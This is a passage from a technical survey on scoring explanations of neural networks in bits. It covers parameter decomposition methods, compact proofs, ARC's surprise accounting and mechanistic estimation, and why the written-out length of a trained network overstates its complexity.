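Naming one of C components takes log2 C bits, and stating how much one of its rank-one parts matters takes another α bits. Two rank-one parts that the network always uses together take 2 log2 C + 2α bits as separate components but log2 C + 2α bits as one, so merging them lowers the score. If α is zero, everything merges into one component, which is the original network. If α is very large, every component has rank one. The score does not count the bits needed to specify the components' weights, so it measures the length of a reference to weights the receiver already has.

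Neither the rank nor the number of components in use changes smoothly during training, so APD uses substitutes for both. It estimates each component's importance from gradients (how quickly the outputs change as the weights change), keeps the k most important, and trains their sum to reproduce the network's output.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct decomposition they believed they knew:

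- One network squeezed 40 input features through 10 numbers. APD found components that matched the 40 corresponding columns of weights almost exactly in direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but were about 6% too small.
- Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second function.
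- In a two-layer version of that network, with 25 neurons per layer, the components correctly spanned both layers, but more of them combined two functions.

These tests show that the method can recover parts that don't line up with individual neurons. But it was impractical for larger networks. Each component is as large as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a model with 67 million weights would take 670 billion numbers. The results also depended heavily on k, which nobody would know in advance for a real network.

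### A short decomposition that explains nothing

A decomposition can be wrong even if its components add up to the network's weights and only a few are needed to reproduce each output. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a spurious decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. For every input in the data, it has an invented simple component that gives the right output on that input when used alone. One last component equals the original weights minus all the invented ones, and is declared unnecessary on every input.

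For example, suppose a network outputs 2a + 3b, so its weights are (2, 3), and the data contain three inputs.

| Input (a, b) | Correct output | Invented component | Output from that component alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 9) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | (7, 3) | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | (5, 0) | 5 |

The invented components add up to (14, 12), so a last component of (−12, −9) brings the total to the required (2, 3). With this set, each input needs only one component, whereas the sensible decomposition, (2, 0) and (0, 3), needs both on the third input. The invented set would therefore do better on a score that counts components in use. Yet anyone could have made it from the list of inputs and outputs without looking at the weights, and it doesn't show which component to use on a new input.

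The ablation test rules out this decomposition. Ablating a component means removing it, wholly or partly. If some components are unnecessary on an input, ablating any combination of them should leave the output unchanged. On the input (1, 0), only (2, 9) is supposed to be necessary. But if we keep (7, 3) as well and remove the other two, the weights become (9, 12) and the output is 9 instead of 2. With the sensible decomposition, we can remove any fraction of (0, 3) and the output is still 2.

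If components pass the test, we can also combine explanations of single inputs. When one set of components explains the first input and another explains the second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. The invented components fail here because (2, 9) and (7, 3) add up to (9, 12) instead of (2, 3).

Braun and colleagues had already described a similar counterexample and adopted the strict ablation condition in response. But checking every combination required too much computation, so APD relied on its gradient estimates.

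### Building the ablation test into training

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the test part of training. Their method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. There can be more pieces than the matrix's rank, so the method can separate procedures that share neurons. A small additional network predicts each piece's causal importance on the current input, a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, so the lower a piece's predicted importance, the more it can shrink. The resulting network must still match the original outputs, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero. The method recovered the expected parts of the toy networks used for APD, and of two harder ones that APD could not decompose properly.

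Random ablations can miss a rare combination that does great damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) that also searches for the worst combination. An optimiser adjusts the multipliers of the supposedly unnecessary pieces, within the limits set by their importance, to change the output as much as possible, and training then reduces the damage. The optimiser can also remove the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its pieces, which counts as unnecessary on every input, so the method cannot leave useful computation there.

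VPD also discourages pieces that do two unrelated jobs. Two procedures that the network never uses together can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix. The penalty on importance does not favor separating them, because one piece is needed each time either procedure is used, whether or not they are split. VPD adds a penalty that grows roughly as n log2 n for a piece needed on n tokens. One piece needed on 512 tokens has a penalty of about 4,600, whereas two pieces needed on 256 tokens each have a combined penalty of about 4,100.

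The argument for the logarithm is based on rounding error. Storing a piece at b bits of precision leaves an error proportional to 2^(−b), which affects the output on each of the n tokens where the piece is needed. If the damage on each token is proportional to the square of the rounding error, keeping the total below a fixed limit requires about (1/2) log2 n bits per number, plus a constant. A standard two-part code uses the same number of bits per parameter, except that here n counts only the tokens where the piece is needed. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the penalty largely because it worked in practice.

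A final step groups pieces from different matrices into larger components, again by description length. With k groups, the total cost is

Σ (number of tokens where the group is needed) × (log2 k + α × rank)

The first term is the length of a message naming the group to someone who already has the whole dictionary. The second is proportional to the length of a message giving the group's weights to someone who is studying only one token. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and the network needs two rank-one pieces equally often. If it needs the second in half the cases where it needs the first, merging them shortens the total only when α is below about 6.6. If it needs the second in nine out of ten of those cases, the limit rises to about 60. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and seldom used the groups, since most single pieces were already interpretable.

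### Results on a language model

VPD split 24 matrices of the four-layer language model into 38,912 rank-one pieces. These matrices hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights. About 10,000 of the pieces remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. Naming those 205 takes about 2,700 bits.

The full set of pieces is no shorter than the matrices. Each piece holds 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so the 10,000 pieces together hold between 15 and 38 million. The description is shorter for each token, because the model then needs only about 1% to 3% as many numbers as the matrices hold.

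The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The loss was 2.72 with all of VPD's pieces and 2.94 with only the pieces marked as important, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and matched the loss of GPT-4 at 10% of its training. VPD replaced nearly the whole network, but that network was much smaller than GPT-4.

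They also compared VPD with transcoders, which imitate a layer's calculation using sparse features. In the small transcoder dictionary, 57% of features matched more than one feature in a dictionary eight times larger, a sign of splitting. The figure for VPD was 2.7%, also across an eightfold difference in size.

Transcoders trained directly on the model's output could raise the loss less than VPD when the test matched their training. The best raised it by 0.18, against 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. But when tested on a different kind of activation, either the original ones or ones altered by earlier transcoders, the same sorts of transcoder raised the loss by 1.6 to 3.5. VPD's results barely changed, probably because its pieces are parts of the original weights, whereas the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors.

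VPD's own robustness is limited. The KL divergence from the original outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging ablation, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. A model that treated every possible next token as equally likely would have a divergence of at most about 11. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces therefore ruins the output, so the lookup-table argument applies to this decomposition to some degree.

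Requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, however. A network can hold more procedures than it has neurons if the unused ones interfere only slightly. Suppose 10,000 unused pieces each add or subtract 0.01 at some point in the network. Their contributions mostly cancel, so the total is typically about 1. But an adversary who keeps the roughly 5,000 positive contributions and removes the rest produces a total of about 50. This would break the network, even though the pieces do nothing useful on that input.

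VPD's final tests use the same ablation for a whole batch of inputs, so that the adversary can't exploit the noise in each one separately. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest a decomposition should at least survive the ablations people are likely to perform when they study or edit the model.

### The weights in use are not the computation

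Bushnaq and colleagues stress that the description length of the weights in use is only a proxy for the description length of the computation. One reason is that a list of pieces omits how they interact. The 205 pieces used on a typical token form 20,910 pairs, and the nonlinear functions between layers can combine their effects in complicated ways. Bushnaq and colleagues drew graphs of how strongly the pieces influence one another, but do not regard the graphs as explanations of the computation. A preliminary analysis suggests that the interactions are simpler than they could have been.

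Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity. In one theoretical construction, layers of only 21 neurons hold 64 separate circuits, and a single rank-one matrix can contain eight of them. The frequency penalty addresses this problem, but there may be others that nobody has noticed.

A description of the weights can also be much longer than a description of the computation. If a network applied the same step in twelve successive layers, VPD would count separate pieces for each layer, while "repeat this step twelve times" would be far shorter. VPD's grouping step misses some regularities of this kind because it only groups pieces that are needed at the same token. A procedure that uses one piece at an earlier token and another at a later token would not be grouped as a unit.

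The reverse can also happen. When adding three-digit numbers, a network that stores a table of all the sums might need only one piece for each sum, which takes about 20 bits to name, while a network that carries needs several. Counting only the weights in use could make the lookup table seem simpler, because the score leaves out the table itself, as if the receiver already had it. Including the table's million entries would reverse the ranking.

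A measure of computational simplicity would have to account for both repetition and stored tables, and specify which operations count as one step. The definition of a succinct algorithm also leaves the choice of step open. Multiplying by a rank-one matrix is a natural step for a network built from matrices, but Bushnaq and colleagues have no reason to believe it is the best choice.

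## How can an explanation of a network's behaviour be scored in bits?

Parameter decomposition looks for short ways to identify the weights a network is using. Another approach scores an explanation by how well it accounts for a fact about the network's behaviour, such as how often it answers correctly. The strictest version of this approach turns the explanation into a mathematical proof.

### Proving that a network is accurate

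Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a transformer to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The transformer has one layer and one attention head, which combines information from the inputs in varying proportions. They trained 151 copies from different random starting weights. On average, a copy was right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

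All the copies work in much the same way. The head gives larger numbers a larger share of its attention, multiplying the share by about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the numbers with the largest shares into the output. Removing the part of this calculation that depends on the order of the inputs hardly changes the accuracy.

Gross and colleagues then devised 102 kinds of proof that a copy's accuracy is at least some value. Each proof pairs a calculation on the weights with a general argument that the result never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short, so the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation is a fair measure of the proof's length.

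The longest calculation runs the network on every input. A much shorter one separates the network into a part that sets the shares, a part that copies, and a direct path from the last input to the output. Because of this separation, a network that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on inputs that mix them. A still shorter calculation considers only pairs of numbers. A number's share depends on its own size and hardly at all on the last input, so this calculation can treat all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them.

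| What the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column gives an estimate of how many free numbers are needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure hold. Proofs that use more of the explanation leave fewer free numbers and are shorter, but their guarantees are weaker.

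The guarantee also depends on how faithful the explanation is. Some of the shorter proofs replace the matrix that sets the shares with a rank-one matrix. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was higher for copies whose real matrix was closer to rank one, although this closeness accounted for at most 41% of the variation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend such proofs as a test for explanations found by any method, because a simple explanation shortens the proof and an accurate one tightens the bound. But the table gives proof length in operations and the bound as a percentage, and without a common unit we can't tell from it whether the second proof is better than the third.

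### A lack of structure is hard to prove

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they have to allow for the worst case. The matrix that sets the shares is a product of several others, each of which is also close to rank one. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of these separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. To tighten it, they would have had to prove that the errors do not line up, and the only way they knew to do this was to multiply out the matrices.

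The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, funded this study. Even so, its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof must cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour. In most of these, nothing systematic is going on, which is very hard to prove. For example, the digits of π look random, but ARC considered a proof of this out of reach.

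ARC therefore proposed heuristic explanations, which assume there is no structure except where somebody has pointed it out. Suppose the two inputs of an AND gate are each TRUE half the time. With no further information, the heuristic estimate is that the inputs are independent and the gate outputs TRUE a quarter of the time. If somebody then points out that one input is always the opposite of the other, the estimate drops to zero.

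ARC wrote a heuristic explanation of the networks that find the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the proof that checks inputs with at most three different numbers, but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees from any of the shorter proofs.

A heuristic estimate can be wrong, and true observations can make it worse. If two correlations in a network cancel out, pointing out only one of them moves the estimate away from the truth, so someone can distort the result by choosing which observations to mention. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that a good estimator should at least be unable to predict its own errors. ARC's researchers tried to formalize this principle, and in two test problems they found barriers to building an accurate estimator that satisfies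 it.

### Surprise accounting on a small circuit

ARC scores a heuristic explanation by adding two amounts of surprise, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the things that had to turn out a certain way for it to hold. The surprise given the explanation is the code length of the behaviour under it. The sum of the two resembles a two-part code and, as ARC notes, the Bayesian information criterion.

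ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top half combines the inputs in pairs through four gates, then two, then one. The bottom half combines the same inputs through another seven gates, and a final gate joins the halves. Every gate is an AND, which outputs TRUE when both its inputs are TRUE, or an OR, which outputs TRUE when at least one is. Some wires carry a NOT, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

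Without an explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. An OR gate with independent, evenly balanced inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each output now takes log2(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and all 256 take 106.25 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND adds 1 bit, for a total of 107.25.

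The next explanation adds a pattern in the NOTs, which appears when each wire in the top half is paired with the corresponding wire in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs that carry the original inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In the other seven pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Each of the 15 pairs had an even chance of breaking this pattern, so the pattern adds 15 bits.

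In return, it shows that the halves tend to disagree. The first eight pairs of wires always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. Each pair then enters a matching pair of gates whose types are still unknown. If one gate is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are also opposite. If both are the same type, their outputs agree as often as they disagree. Averaged over the possible types, the correlation halves at each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and then −0.125 between the inputs to the last gate. The probability that this gate outputs TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. All 256 outputs now take 91.17 bits. The explanation has added 15 bits and shortened the outputs by 15.08, which brings the total to 107.17.

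The complete explanation adds that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. These seven matches add 7 bits. The correlation now stays at −1 throughout, so the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. One of the two halves is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE and no surprise is left.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
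|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC argues that 23 bits is the lowest total surprise to expect for this circuit. It chose the gates and NOTs of the top half at random, negated a copy to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. The explanation records all of that design and the rest is random, so there is no more structure to exploit unless the construction happened to be redundant. ARC's general test is that if an explanation's total surprise equals the number of bits of selection that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

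The construction does contain a redundancy, because the output is always TRUE as long as the two halves are never both FALSE, which is a weaker condition than exact negation. If the last gates of the two halves were both ORs, the output would still always be TRUE, and only two ANDs could make it FALSE. Similarly, for each earlier pair of matching gates, only one of the four possible combinations could make the output FALSE. Depending on the NOTs in between, it is either two ANDs or two ORs. A pair avoids that combination with probability 3/4, so checking that it does adds 0.415 bits instead of 1. Over seven pairs, this reduces the total from 23 to about 18.9 bits, and the argument is still a full proof. So 23 bits is the minimum for explaining how ARC built the circuit, but slightly more than is needed to explain why the output is always TRUE.

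### Three ways to price an explanation

The bits are easy to count for the circuit because every observation has two possible outcomes. For other explanations, the first term of the sum has at least three candidates.

An explanation can be scored partly by its description length. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), in which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu introduced heuristic estimators, sketched a score equal to the logarithm of the estimated probability minus the length of the argument. They wanted a score that treats a check of every input as a valid but bad explanation, since each of its steps works out by coincidence. But they considered plain length too crude, because some steps of an argument are more surprising than others.

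Description length also depends on the estimator, the procedure that turns an explanation into a prediction. Suppose the estimator has a built-in option to run the circuit on every input. Selecting that option takes one bit and leaves no surprise, so the total is 1 bit, compared with 23, even though we have learned nothing about the circuit.

Another candidate is information gain, which compares the probability that the explanation gives to the facts it mentions with their probability under a default assumption. If an AND and an OR are equally likely by default, learning that the final gate is an OR raises its probability from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1 bit. For a matching pair of gates, learning that they are of opposite types raises the probability of the actual combination from 1/4 to 1/2, again 1 bit. The two measures agree here, but they can differ for a network's activations. A message that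 marks two neurons as correlated has the same length whether the correlation is 0.5 or 0.9, but the information gain is about 0.2 bits per input at 0.5 and 1.2 at 0.9. Information gain also needs a default distribution. Coin tosses are a natural default for gates, but there is no obvious equivalent for activations or weights.

Gross and colleagues measured proofs by the number of operations needed to get from the explanation to the estimate. This closes the loophole in description length, because the measure counts all the operations of an estimator that runs every input. It also counts work that the other measures ignore, such as carrying the correlations from layer to layer once somebody has noticed the pattern of NOTs. But operations are not bits, so adding them to the remaining surprise requires a conversion rate, and nobody has given a reason to prefer one rate over another.

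### The price depends on what else was possible

Counting an OR gate as 1 bit of information assumes that the gate could only have been an AND or an OR, and that both were equally likely. ARC calls this kind of background assumption a reference class. Its reference class contains every circuit of this shape, with an even chance of AND or OR at each gate and of a NOT on each wire. If each gate could also have been one of two other types, with all four equally likely, noticing the OR would take 2 bits. Specifying which of the 15 gates it was would take almost 4 more.

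A modest change to the reference class can reverse a close ranking. Suppose only a quarter of its wires carry a NOT. Two matching wires then have a 0.625 probability of being the same and 0.375 of being different. The seven "same" pairs and eight "different" pairs take about 16.1 bits instead of 15, which raises the explanation with the NOT pattern to about 108.2 bits and makes it worse than the explanation that mentions only the final OR. The complete explanation is still far better, at about 24 bits. The choice of reference class therefore matters little when the gaps are wide, as with the choice of universal computer for Kolmogorov complexity.

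When readers raised this objection in 2024, ARC agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary and said that it was one obstacle to a formal theory and that the core issue remained unresolved. ARC would like to allow explanations that use different reference classes, combine several, or rest on a judgement about what is likely that corresponds to no exact prior, rather than fix a single class. That flexibility suits the variety of things people notice about networks, but it also lets two careful people give the same explanation different scores.

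### Choosing a model and explaining a given one

ARC says that surprise accounting shares a basic idea with minimum description length (MDL), but the two answer different questions. MDL is a way to choose a model for some data. For the circuit, the natural data are the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE, and the model with the shortest total description ignores its input and outputs TRUE. If the model has to consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, "the first input OR its negation" is enough.

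That model summarises the circuit's behaviour perfectly but doesn't show why this arrangement of 15 gates behaves that way. Surprise accounting can't replace the circuit with a simpler one. It has to identify which features of the given circuit make the constant output unsurprising, so the 23-bit explanation has to mention the gates.

The same contrast applies to the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. "It returns the largest number" is a short description with very few exceptions, so MDL correctly ranks it above the list of weights as a model of the outputs. But it describes only the behaviour, whereas surprise accounting requires an explanation of why these weights, out of all the settings the network could have had, compute the largest number almost every time. MDL can also be applied to the weights or the activations, as with sparse autoencoders, but then a description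 scores better for capturing any regularity, whether or not that regularity contributes to the behaviour.

Surprise accounting does not always favour a clever mechanism. If a network has memorised a set of facts, the explanation may be a lookup table, which takes about as many bits to describe as the facts themselves. By ARC's standard, the table is good enough unless somebody finds an explanation with a lower total number of bits.

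### Scores for small trained networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *AlgZoo* (2026) applies the measure to trained networks. AlgZoo is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Here ARC treats an explanation as a "mechanistic estimate" of a network's accuracy, deduced from the network's structure rather than extrapolated from sample runs. ARC considers a network fully understood when the estimate's total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

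The smallest network that ARC works through has 10 weights. It reads two numbers, reports which is smaller, and is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. The difference between its two outputs is always a positive multiple of one number minus a positive multiple of the other, and the multiples take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of the regions, it is enough to know which multiple is larger. In the other two, the multiples have to be almost equal for the network to be right, and they match to one part in 2^11. The account runs as follows:

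- The signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of four weights is larger than 1 in size, cost 14 bits.
- The larger multiple in each of four regions costs 4 bits.
- The near-equality in each of two regions costs 11 bits, or 22 in all.

The total is 40 bits, compared with 320 for the uncompressed weights at 32 bits each. The calculation also predicts the error rate almost exactly, so little surprise remains. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible figure for the optimisation that training applied, because training probably had to make those multiples nearly equal. But nobody measured that optimisation, and the circuit shows that an explanation with a lower total can exist even when the two numbers match.

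Checking the regions one at a time works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The bits needed to check them would soon exceed the length of the weights, which is an upper limit on the bits of optimisation. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for a network with 32 weights that handles lists of three numbers, and thinks it has "more-or-less" a full understanding of that network.

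The next network ARC studied closely has 432 weights, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, holds roughly the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Using similar features, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other neurons are densely connected, the small errors in the analysis accumulate, and ARC could not use what it knew to estimate that network's accuracy. What ARC learned about the five neurons therefore has no score in bits, because surprise accounting can only score an explanation that predicts something.

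### From bits to computing time

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since put less weight on surprise accounting. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a more practical target, the matching sampling principle. Running a network on random inputs gives an estimate of its average output, with a squared error inversely proportional to the number of runs. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well in the same computing time.

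Under this principle, an explanation may be as long as the network and just as hard for a person to read. Its length is capped but no longer counts towards a score. This leaves a loophole similar to the one in description length, because the explanation could simply state the average output. ARC closes the loophole by testing the estimator on a randomly chosen question about the network, so a single memorised answer is of little use.

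Much depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. The usual explanation is that a mechanistic estimator must never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough argument gives 0 as a network's average output, but a hundred random inputs all produce 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its total for only those hundred inputs, until it had a structural reason to expect the same result on others.

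Random, untrained networks have been the easiest case. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports estimates that clearly beat sampling for wide random networks. The methods pass an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of running particular inputs. In June 2026, Hilton, Christiano and Wu invited the public to improve on these methods for random networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, offering at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

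A stronger conjecture might have replaced the informal word "mechanistic" with a formal test. It held that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by enough that the sum of its squared errors over ever larger computing budgets is finite. For sampling the sum is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Researchers could then have searched for estimators with this property and hoped that they would be mechanistic. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample, which an internal OpenAI model found and the proof checker Lean confirmed. The test had another weakness, since methods that spread their sample inputs evenly often pass it without being mechanistic. ARC regards the result as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle.

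Unlike random networks, trained networks have structure that training has put into their weights, and an estimator needs a description of that structure. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests supplying a more structured probability distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn. Such a distribution would be a compressed description of the weights. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer explicitly links this idea to Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication. For a system like AlphaZero, Winer suggests a series of programs that produce the weights, starting with a very short, slow one and moving to longer, faster ones. Winer also concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

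## Why is the written-out length of a trained network misleading?

The uncompressed length of a network, which is its number of weights multiplied by the number of bits per weight, has so far served mainly as an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights. For trained networks, this limit is usually far too high.

### One length for every network of the same design

The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into components has 67 million weights, which take up about 1.07 billion bits at 16 bits each. The length was the same before training, when all the weights were random, and would be the same if the model had been trained on shuffled words. Uncompressed length therefore can't rank two networks of the same design or reflect any change made by training.

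The written-out length of a trained network varies between designs according to their capacity. In Blier and Ollivier's comparison, the labels can account for at most 0.04% of the length of the uncompressed CIFAR-10 classifier, because the labels, the images and the training recipe are enough to rebuild its weights.

Statisticians traditionally want a model to have fewer parameters than training examples, yet many networks break this rule and still do well on new data. Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, replace the number of parameters in the rule with the number of bits needed to encode a solution. If a network fits n yes-or-no labels using far fewer than n bits of information from them, it can't have memorised them all and must have captured some regularity, however many weights it has. Counting weights overestimates this information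 whenever many settings of the weights fit equally well. If S of the N possible settings fit, narrowing the N down to those S takes log2 N − log2 S bits, rather than the log2 N bits needed to write out one setting.

### Reordered neurons and rotated layers

Some of those equivalent settings are easy to count. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output, because the next layer adds up the same products in a different order. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) gives the algebra, which requires only that the layer apply its simple function to each neuron separately. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1000! possible orders, and an uncompressed description wastes log2(1000!), or about 8,530 bits, by recording one of them.

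If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, its two million weights take up 32 million bits at 16 bits each, and this waste is under 0.03% of that. The share shrinks as networks get wider, because doubling the width adds about one bit of waste per neuron but doubles the 32,000 bits that each neuron's weights take up. Bernstein and Yue conclude that reordering can't explain why very wide networks generalise, though they don't rule out other symmetries that are harder to count.

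Rotations are one such symmetry. Where no function acts on each activation separately, we can rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights. A rotation of d activations has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, so this redundancy grows with the square of the width, as the number of weights does. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (2024) reports saving 3–5% of the bits in language models already pruned with SliceGPT, a method that rotates activations and drops the least useful directions.

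The saving comes from the bits-back argument that Hinton and van Camp used for noisy weights. To save bits by reordering, the sender takes 8,530 bits of some other message, uses them to choose one of the 1000! orders, and sends the neurons in that order. The receiver sorts the neurons into an agreed standard order and recovers the other message from how they were shuffled. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) describes the version for rotations, where the sender also transmits a few extra bits to settle some signs. Correcting numerical errors takes more bits, and making this efficient for networks with very few bits per weight is an open problem.

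### What the random start leaves behind

Random weights add to the written-out length even when they do nothing, like those of the unit with no effect on the output. Bernstein and Yue describe a more extreme case. Instead of training a network, we have a pseudorandom generator produce one complete setting of the weights after another until one fits the data. The seed and the number of the successful draw are enough to rebuild the network.

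If a fraction p of all weight settings fits the data, the search takes 1/p draws on average. At most one search in a thousand takes more than a thousand times that many, so the number of the successful draw almost always fits in log2(1/p) + 10 bits. If one setting in a billion fits, that is about 40 bits plus the seed, whether the network has a thousand weights or 67 million. The remaining bits in the uncompressed length are output from the random number generator.

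Ordinary training doesn't work by repeated draws, and for most real tasks p is far smaller than one in a billion. But training also starts from random weights, and it might not overwrite all of them. If it left one in a hundred of the language model's weights at their starting values, those weights would add about 10.7 million bits to the uncompressed length, and we couldn't tell from the length alone which bits were left over and which were learned.

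### How many digits does a weight have?

In theory a weight is a real number with infinitely many digits, so its uncompressed length is infinite. As Musat notes, this would make networks more powerful than any Turing machine, because a single weight could hold unlimited information. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network could store an entire body of text as the digits of one weight. Counting weights would make that network look very simple, and so would penalizing large weights, since the number could be tiny and still have a million digits.

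The written-out length depends on the precision someone chooses for the weights. The 67-million-weight model takes 0.54 billion bits at 8 bits per weight and 2.1 billion at 32.

A fixed storage format also uses the same number of bits for simple and complicated numbers. Abudy and colleagues instead write each weight as a fraction and count the bits in its numerator and denominator. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, which takes five binary digits, while the smaller weight 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000, which takes 27. Each weight also needs a sign and some bits to mark where its numerator and denominator end.

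### The smallest network that computes a function

Musat's theorem avoids these problems by measuring the network with the smallest norm that computes a function f, instead of a given network. Unused units, leftovers and the order of the neurons don't affect this minimum, and each weight has a fixed precision. The proof that the smallest norm approaches K(f) / log2 K(f) turns networks into short programs and short programs into small networks.

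We can turn a network into a program by removing the neurons whose incoming weights are all zero, then listing the positions and values of the remaining non-zero weights. If N non-zero weights remain, each position takes about log2 N bits and each value takes a few bits on average. A network with N small non-zero weights therefore computes a function whose Kolmogorov complexity is at most about N log2 N bits.

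For the opposite direction, we take the shortest program for f, which is n bits long, and store it in a square table of weights as a pattern of zero and non-zero entries. A small circuit reads the table one entry at a time, and a fixed set of other weights simulates a universal computer running the program. The position of each non-zero entry can encode close to log2 n bits, so about n / log2 n non-zero entries are enough to store the program when n is very large.

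The two bounds converge slowly. For a program of a million bits, the construction in the proof uses a table with 2,518 rows and columns and about 375,000 non-zero entries. That is over seven times the 50,000 given by the formula, not counting the circuit that reads the table. At a billion bits, the construction still uses nearly three times the formula's figure. A tighter construction would use fewer entries, but the formula describes a limit and shouldn't be read as an estimate for a network of ordinary size.

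Weight decay is the common practice of penalising the norm of a network's weights by shrinking them a little at each training step. It follows from Musat's theorem that if this penalty has the right strength for the task, the best possible result of training compresses the data as well as the shortest two-part code, in the limit of very complex tasks. This could help explain why networks with small weights generalise better. But training may not reach the best possible result, and the theorem doesn't cover most language models, because they apply each layer only once per token they produce.

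The equivalence also doesn't extend to networks chosen at random. Musat considers ever larger networks whose weights are independent random draws. Depending on the expected number of non-zero weights, either almost none of the networks have a small norm or almost all of them never produce any output. So the theorem gives no reason to think that a random starting point is close to a short program.

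### Does training find the shortest network?

Abudy and colleagues tested whether a network that starts with a short, perfect solution still has it after training. Their six tasks were to predict the next symbol in strings that follow a simple grammar, such as some a's followed by the same number of b's, or correctly nested brackets. For each task they had a small recurrent network that gave every possible next symbol the right probability. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries values forward. They had built some of these networks by hand, and genetic searches had found the others.

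The MDL score was the length of a two-part code for the network and the training strings. The network's part lists its units, their functions, their connections, and the weights as fractions. This length jumps when a weight changes slightly, so gradient-based training can't minimise it. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. They put one copy of the perfect network into the starting population and ran the search with different penalties. An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares.

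The table gives results for three of the six tasks. Each entry lists the selected network's length in bits, then how far its code length on a nearly exhaustive set of test strings exceeded the theoretical minimum.

| Task | Perfect network | MDL | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
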